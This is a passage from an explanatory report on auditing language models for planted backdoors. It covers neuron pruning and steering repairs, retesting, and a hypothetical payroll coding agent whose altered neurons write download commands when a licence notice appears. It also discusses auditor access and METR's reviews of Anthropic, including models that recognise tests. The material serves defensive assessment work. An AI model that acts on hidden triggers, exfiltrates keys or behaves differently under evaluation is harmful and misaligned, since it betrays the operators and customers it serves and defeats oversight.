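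Vörös, Gelman and colleagues, in *LLM Backdoor Activations Stick Together*, take a cruder approach, which Vörös presented under the name LLMBotomy. It needs no knowledge of the trigger:

1. Plant several known backdoors in the model.
2. Find the neurons that matter most when these backdoors are active, using the size of each activation and how strongly a small change in it would affect the output.
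3. Remove from the list the neurons that also matter for ordinary text.
4. Add random noise to the rest.

Vörös's *LLMBotomy* describes adding noise to about two neurons in every 100,000 in a Pythia model. Afterwards, only 1.7% of the words in the backdoors' outputs still appeared, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 1.6%. For Llama 2, the figures were 5% and 3.5%. The third step is essential. Without it, a model in one of the paper's examples continued a passage about a television character with stray letters and exclamation marks.

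Sandoval's steering aims to produce a working program without the vulnerability, whereas LLMBotomy counts as successful if the malicious words disappear, even if gibberish replaces them. In another of the slides' examples, "Delete a folder on your computer" became ", a x, on o". Gibberish is safer than a destructive command, but a customer would still have a model that fails whenever the trigger appears. Steering's practical weakness is that anyone who loads the checkpoint on a server without the vectors gets the unrepaired model.

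An operator can also leave the model unchanged and correct its output. *SecReason* (2026) describes a system that checks code drafts in the model's written reasoning and guides the model to fix them before it answers. On tasks where the model had introduced vulnerabilities, the share of secure, working programs rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%, though these tasks had the most room for improvement. The system depends on rules for recognising each vulnerability, so it suits known kinds of coding mistakes better than unknown backdoors.

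### Why the place to look may not be the place to edit

The layer where an analyst finds a flaw may not be the best place to repair it, although Sandoval's account suggests repairing it there. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that carried a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. They then edited the weights in different layers to change the fact. The tracing results barely predicted how well an edit to a given layer would work, and they could often change a fact by editing a layer that tracing had not identified.

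Part of the reason is that the residual stream is a sum, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one contributed. Suppose an early layer adds 4 to the score of a harmful action, a later layer adds nothing, and the model takes the action if the total exceeds 2. The analyst would trace the behaviour to the early layer, but could stop it by making the later layer subtract 3:

4 + 0 = 4, so the model takes the action

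4 − 3 = 1, so it does not

The cause is still there, so if a variant of the trigger makes the early layer add 6, the total is 3 and the action returns.

Tests on backdoors support the same conclusion. In Gemma, the backdoor signal that NEEDLE targets becomes clearer from the middle layers onwards, and Kim and colleagues normally edit layers 12 to 34. Editing layers 1 to 22 instead reduced attack success in one test from 3% to 0%, but increased the loss of ability from 0.2% to about 3.5%. The best place to edit therefore depended on both where the signal was strongest and how much loss of ability the operator would accept.

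Whether a repair seems to work can also depend on how success is measured. Researchers subtracted a backdoor vector from a Llama 2 model that refused every request containing a trigger. Subtracting it at layer 20 eliminated the exact refusal most often, but the model then mostly gave a slightly different refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

Insecure code may not trace to a single place in the model either. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to study how well each layer distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code. They argue that the relevant information is spread over several layers and can become harder to detect near the output. Their fine-tuning method, which therefore draws on several layers, raised the rate of secure and correct code by an average of 11.9% over strong alternatives. This doesn't directly contradict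 Sandoval, because a probe shows where information is available, and a repair has to change what the model does with it. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) tests causes more directly by disabling attention heads, then steers the model with separate directions for safety and correctness.

Tracing is still useful because it suggests where to try edits first. The assessor should treat each suggested location as a hypothesis, try edits at other layers too, and choose between the edits by testing them on prompts not used for tracing.

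### Testing the repaired model

The retest should start with the original trigger, on new prompts. A repaired model should answer as if the trigger were absent, so the tester has to compare the answers with those to the same prompts without it. Counting only the attacker's exact output can be badly misleading. In the Llama 2 experiment, the exact refusal became about 95% less common, but even at the best layer only 30.5% of triggered prompts received a good answer, compared with an expected 65.6%:

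30.5 / 65.6 ≈ 46%

By this measure, the repair was less than half complete. Even a small remaining rate can matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. At 5% per attempt, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The tester should then try near variants, such as parts of the trigger, its words in another order, and the same idea in different words. The backdoor in Gaperon-8B worked with most word orders, so a repair fitted to one phrase could leave other orderings working. For a flaw like insecure code, the variants are new tasks that could lead to the same vulnerability. Sandoval recommends testing steering on both the cases that motivated it and inputs designed to get around it.

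An assessor should test general ability separately, on the operator's own tasks as well as on standard benchmarks. The tests should include harmful requests, because a repair can weaken refusals while hardly changing benchmark scores. For code, the same test should measure both security and function, because an empty program would pass a test of security alone. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues) questions whether reported gains in secure code come from real security reasoning or from pattern matching that masks the vulnerabilities. An assessor can check for such pattern matching by rewriting the tasks to remove familiar patterns.

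Finally, the assessor should search again for other routes to the same harm, preferably with a detection method that the repair did not rely on. An attacker may have planted a second trigger, or the model may still produce the behaviour through components the edit did not change. A short round of fine-tuning on harmless data can show whether the old behaviour returns, which matters most if the customer plans to train the model further. If it returns, the assessor should recommend replacing the checkpoint, and the operator should keep the model away from sensitive data and tools until it is replaced.

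## How are the three reviews combined, and what can the assessor certify?

The three reviews have to share a limited budget, and each can save the others time by narrowing what they look for. Trail of Bits argues that failures in AI systems tend to occur where disciplines meet, and that "a single-track review misses them". The firm sells multidisciplinary reviews, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but poisoned chat templates and BadEngram support it. An invented example shows how the reviews can work together.

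### The system and the threat model

A payroll-software company wants to run a coding agent on its own servers. A contractor has fine-tuned an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on the company's code and stores the fine-tuned model in an online repository. The agent reads bug reports, some from customers, and edits the source code. It tests its changes through a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and then proposes the changes to a developer. It handles about 200 tasks a day. The company has paid for 20 working days of assessment, about as long as Trail of Bits spent on its YOLOv7 review, which didn't examine any weights.

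The scope includes the model as deployed, the server, the agent program, the shell and everything the shell can reach. It excludes the base model's original training and the contractor's computers, but the assessor still has to consider how these could affect the parts in scope. Crighton and colleagues did this in their YOLOv7 review, without looking for threats to the out-of-scope components themselves. In this assessment, the assessor assumes that someone may have broken into the contractor's computers and asks what that person could change.

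The company most wants to protect its customers' payroll data, its source code and the key it uses to publish new releases. The threat model names four possible attackers:

- a customer who writes a bug report
- someone who can change the contractor's repository
- the author of a software package that the agent installs
- an employee who can overwrite the stored model, a risk that Zeng and colleagues also raise for companies that develop their own models

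The assessor asks for the deployed weights, the version the company originally approved and the official base model. They also ask for the contractor's training data and settings, all the source code and start-up scripts, the server logs, and a copy of the whole system with dummy passwords and the same type of processor.

### Twenty working days

There is no standard way to divide the time, but this would be a reasonable plan:

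| Days | Work | What the next stage gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the scope, collect the files and record their fingerprints | A list of exactly what to test |
| 2–5 | Architecture review | The worst outcomes, in order |
| 6–9 | Code review | Files that are safe to load and match those on the server |
| 10–14 | Interpretability | Inputs that make the worst outcomes more likely |
| 15–16 | Outside tests of the whole system | Evidence of whether the suspected attacks work |
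| 17–18 | Written report and a meeting with the developers | Findings and recommended fixes |
| 19–20 | Retest, once the company has made the fixes | A list of what remains |

The architecture review comes first because its ranking guides the rest of the assessment. The code review must come before the interpretability work, since loading an untrusted model can compromise the assessor's machine. If the model came with its own Python code, the assessor would move a day or two from studying the weights to reviewing the code. Five days is enough to compare versions of the model and follow one or two leads, but not to train a sparse autoencoder and trace circuits as well.

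On day 3, the assessor finds that the shell can reach any internet address and read the release key. Any command the model writes could therefore lead to altered payroll software on customers' machines, so the assessor puts harmful shell commands at the top of the list. Even an edit as small as the one in the Lazarus attack could do this.

The assessor now narrows the interpretability work from a search for any backdoor to a search for whatever makes the model more likely to write a command that downloads and runs a program. One way to measure this is to take the score of the tokens that begin such a command and subtract the score of those that begin the usual command.

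The code review finds no malicious code in the files. But the weights on the server have a different fingerprint from the version the company approved in September. The start-up script specifies the contractor's repository but not a revision, so the server downloaded a newer version when it last restarted. Without the fingerprint check, the assessor might have spent five days studying a model that the company no longer runs.

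On day 10, the assessor compares the deployed model with the approved version and the base model. Five neurons in the last feed-forward layer have changed far more than the rest, and each strongly promotes a token common in download commands. The assessor runs the model on 20,000 of the company's files and bug reports to find out what activates these neurons. Most of the passages with the strongest activations contain the same licence notice from an old code library.

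After this discovery, the assessor returns to the earlier reviews. According to the data-flow diagram, the notice could reach the model through source files, installed packages or bug reports, so a customer could supply it. The agent's code copies the first lines of every open file into the prompt, so the notice also appears by chance in about one task in 50.

### Three findings

The findings below follow Trail of Bits' format in a shorter form, with a confidence rating and a retest added.

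The architecture review found that the agent's shell can read the release key and send it anywhere. The assessor demonstrated this by typing a command into the copy of the system and receiving the dummy key on an outside test server, without needing approval. The severity is high because anyone with the real key could publish software to every customer. Confidence is also high because the test worked every time and did not depend on the model's behaviour. The company should remove the key from the agent's environment, let a separate service publish releases after a person approves them, and restrict the shell to an internal store of software packages. In the retest, the assessor repeats the command and then tries to reach the internet through the package store, as OpenAI's agents did. Both attempts should fail. The assessor also gives the agent 50 ordinary tasks before and after the changes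 to check that it is still useful.

The code review found that the server loads whatever model is newest in the contractor's repository. The evidence is the start-up script, the mismatched fingerprints and a log entry for the download. Severity is high because anyone who can write to the repository can replace the model without the company noticing. Confidence in the finding is also high. In the short term, the company should specify an exact revision and have the server check the fingerprint before loading. In the long term, it should keep its own copy of the model and require a second person to approve changes. To retest the fix, the assessor changes one byte in a test copy of the weights and confirms that the server refuses to load it.

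The interpretability work found that five neurons can make the model write download commands after the licence notice. The assessor tried 400 tasks with the notice and the same 400 without it:

| Model | With the notice | Without the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed version | 12 download commands (3%) | 0 |
| Deployed version, with the five neurons restored to their approved values | 0 | 0 |

The severity is high as long as the shell can reach the release key. The assessor has high confidence that these neurons cause the commands but low confidence that anyone planted them, because the contractor's training data may have contained installation scripts with the same notice. The company should return to the approved version, which does not have the changed neurons, keep the newer file for investigation, and ask the contractor how the change happened. The assessor then repeats the 800 tests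 on the restored version, adds tests with variants of the notice, and compares the restored version with the base model neuron by neuron.

### Why a suspicious feature is hard to rate

The code finding is easy to rate because the script does the same thing at every restart. The assessor can name who is able to exploit it and show the result. For the five neurons, even the likelihood of harm is hard to estimate. If the licence notice appears by chance in 2% of tasks and leads to a download command in 3% of those, then 200 tasks a day produce

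200 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.12 commands a day

or about one every eight days. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for chance. A customer who put the notice in 50 bug reports would have a 78% chance of at least one command:

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The notice may also be only part of the real trigger. With the complete trigger, the model might write the command nearly every time, as the smallest model edited with Lazarus did. The assessor cannot measure that rate without finding the rest of the trigger, which may not exist.

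The severity is uncertain too, because the tests only show which commands the model wrote after this notice, and another input might produce something worse. The harm also depends on the system, so the same neurons become less dangerous once the shell can't reach the release key or the internet. The assessor should therefore give two severity ratings, one for the current system and one for the system after the architecture fix. The fix might lower the rating from high only to medium, because a model with hidden behaviour could still put a flaw in the code it proposes.

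The confidence rating also needs to be split. A single "medium" rating would combine strong evidence that the neurons cause the commands with weak evidence that someone planted them. Readers would probably take that rating as a judgement about the contractor.

The company can act before it settles the question of intent. Returning to the approved version takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it is worth doing even if the chance of a backdoor is small. If the only fix were expensive retraining, the company would have more reason to investigate further first.

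### The dispute over access

This assessor has the weights because the model is open. If the company had instead rented a model through a provider's interface, the architecture finding would be the same, because the shell and its permissions would still belong to the company. But the assessor could not check which weights the provider had loaded, or compare neurons between versions.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors of advanced models need more than the ability to send queries. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to build stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This information helps auditors decide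 what to test and examine how the developer made the model. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose what access they had, because the meaning of a result depends on it.

Later experiments support only part of this case. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools found more hidden behaviours than the white-box ones, and the original auditing game did not separate how much the weights helped from how much the training data helped. The case is stronger for planted edits, because an auditor needs access to both a model and its base model to compare their neurons.

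Developers worry about theft because every extra copy of the weights must be protected, and anyone who steals one can remove the model's refusals. They also worry about disclosing information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of computing resources and training, is commercially sensitive.

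Several arrangements fall between an ordinary user's access and a full copy of the weights:

| Access | What the assessor can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test inputs and outputs | Cannot inspect the weights or activations |
| Internal documents | Check the developer's evidence and ask questions | Depends on the developer's own tests |
| Remote analysis | Send analysis programs to the developer's servers and receive the results | The developer decides which programs may run |
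| Supervised work on site | Use internal tools on the developer's equipment | The developer may control what the assessor publishes |
| A copy of the weights | Run any analysis independently | Highest risk of theft, and no view of the training unless the developer also shares its records |

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards for deeper access. Remote analysis, a technical safeguard, can give an assessor most of the benefits of white-box access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Supervised work on site is a physical safeguard, and a confidentiality agreement is a legal one.

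In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. The article quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

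### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews show how much outside assessors can conclude in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on separate claims that a reviewer can assess one at a time. For example, it claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that deliberately engineered misalignment, the category closest to a planted backdoor, poses little risk.

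METR's October review of this argument is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report. They had started before the new access arrangement and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

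Jurkovic and colleagues therefore assessed Anthropic's argument without inspecting the models. Even with this limited access, they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their conclusion may not last long. If the risk is low because the models cannot do much harm, more capable models will need a new assessment.

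METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) questioned how well Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would detect problems, given that the model can recognise tests. For that review, METR received passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

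METR had much deeper access for the two assessments it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that this access came with limits on publication. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

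Deeper access can make an assessor's conclusion better informed but harder for outsiders to check. METR's agreement with Anthropic helps because it lets METR disclose whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. An assessor should ask for the same terms before starting, while it can still refuse the work.

### What the EU code and the White House Accord require

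The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, these developers should bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. A developer is exempt from using independent evaluators if, for example, it can show that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators should have adequate access, but the Code doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights.

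The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee. As Mascellino describes them, none of the layers specifies access to weights.

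The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later, by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor could satisfy the Accord's general wording by checking that a company follows its own procedures, without looking for a backdoor in any model. Such a check can be useful, and in the payroll example it could have caught the unapproved model update. But a customer who hears that a model has "passed an audit" should ask what the auditor examined and what access they had.

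### Four possible verdicts

After the retest, the payroll company will probably want to know whether the model is safe. The assessor can give more precise answers, and each needs different evidence.

| Verdict | What it means | What the assessor could write in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw found | The stated methods found nothing in the stated time | "In the restored model, our tests found no unexpected download commands" |
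| Specified attacks ruled out | A named attack cannot succeed under stated conditions | "The server will not load weights that differ from the approved file" |
| Damage contained | A misbehaving model cannot cause certain kinds of harm | "Commands from the agent cannot reach the release key or the internet" |
| Model safe | The model will not cause serious harm in any expected use | Nothing, because the evidence cannot support it |

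"No flaw found" is the weakest of the four. Crighton and colleagues warn that security assessments have limited time and often rely on information from the client, so their findings are not a comprehensive list of flaws. Suppose that the assessor runs 3,000 ordinary tasks on the restored model and sees no unexpected download command. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about

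3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

At 200 tasks a day, that would be one command every five days. Even this limit applies only to tasks like those tested, and does not cover an attacker who knows a trigger. The assessor should therefore state the methods, the number of tests and the parts that nobody examined.

To rule out an attack, the assessor has to describe it exactly and check the mechanism that prevents it. The server's fingerprint check rules out a changed weights file if the attacker cannot also change the start-up script or the list of approved fingerprints. Attacks that use behaviour learned during training are harder to rule out, because the file may already have contained a backdoor when it was approved.

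The assessor can certify that damage is contained without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. To support this verdict, the assessor takes the model's place, runs the commands an attacker would want and confirms that the controls stop them. The verdict covers only the kinds of harm it names. In the payroll case, the agent could still propose code with a hidden flaw, so the company also needs developers to check the agent's changes carefully. The verdict also depends on the diagram being complete, because a command could get out through a connection the assessor missed.

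To certify that a model is safe, an assessor would have to show that it will not cause serious harm through any input, tool or later change its use might involve. Testing cannot cover all of these, and no existing detector has a known miss rate for every kind of backdoor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about the risk of losing control of AI. She worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

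The payroll company can still decide without that certificate. If the fixes pass the retest, the assessor could recommend running the agent as long as it uses the approved file, it has no access to the release key or the open internet, and a developer reviews every change. The recommendation should name the events that would end it, such as a new model version, another tool or a different type of processor. Before deploying an update from the contractor, the company can repeat the comparison with the approved version, which should take much less than 20 days.
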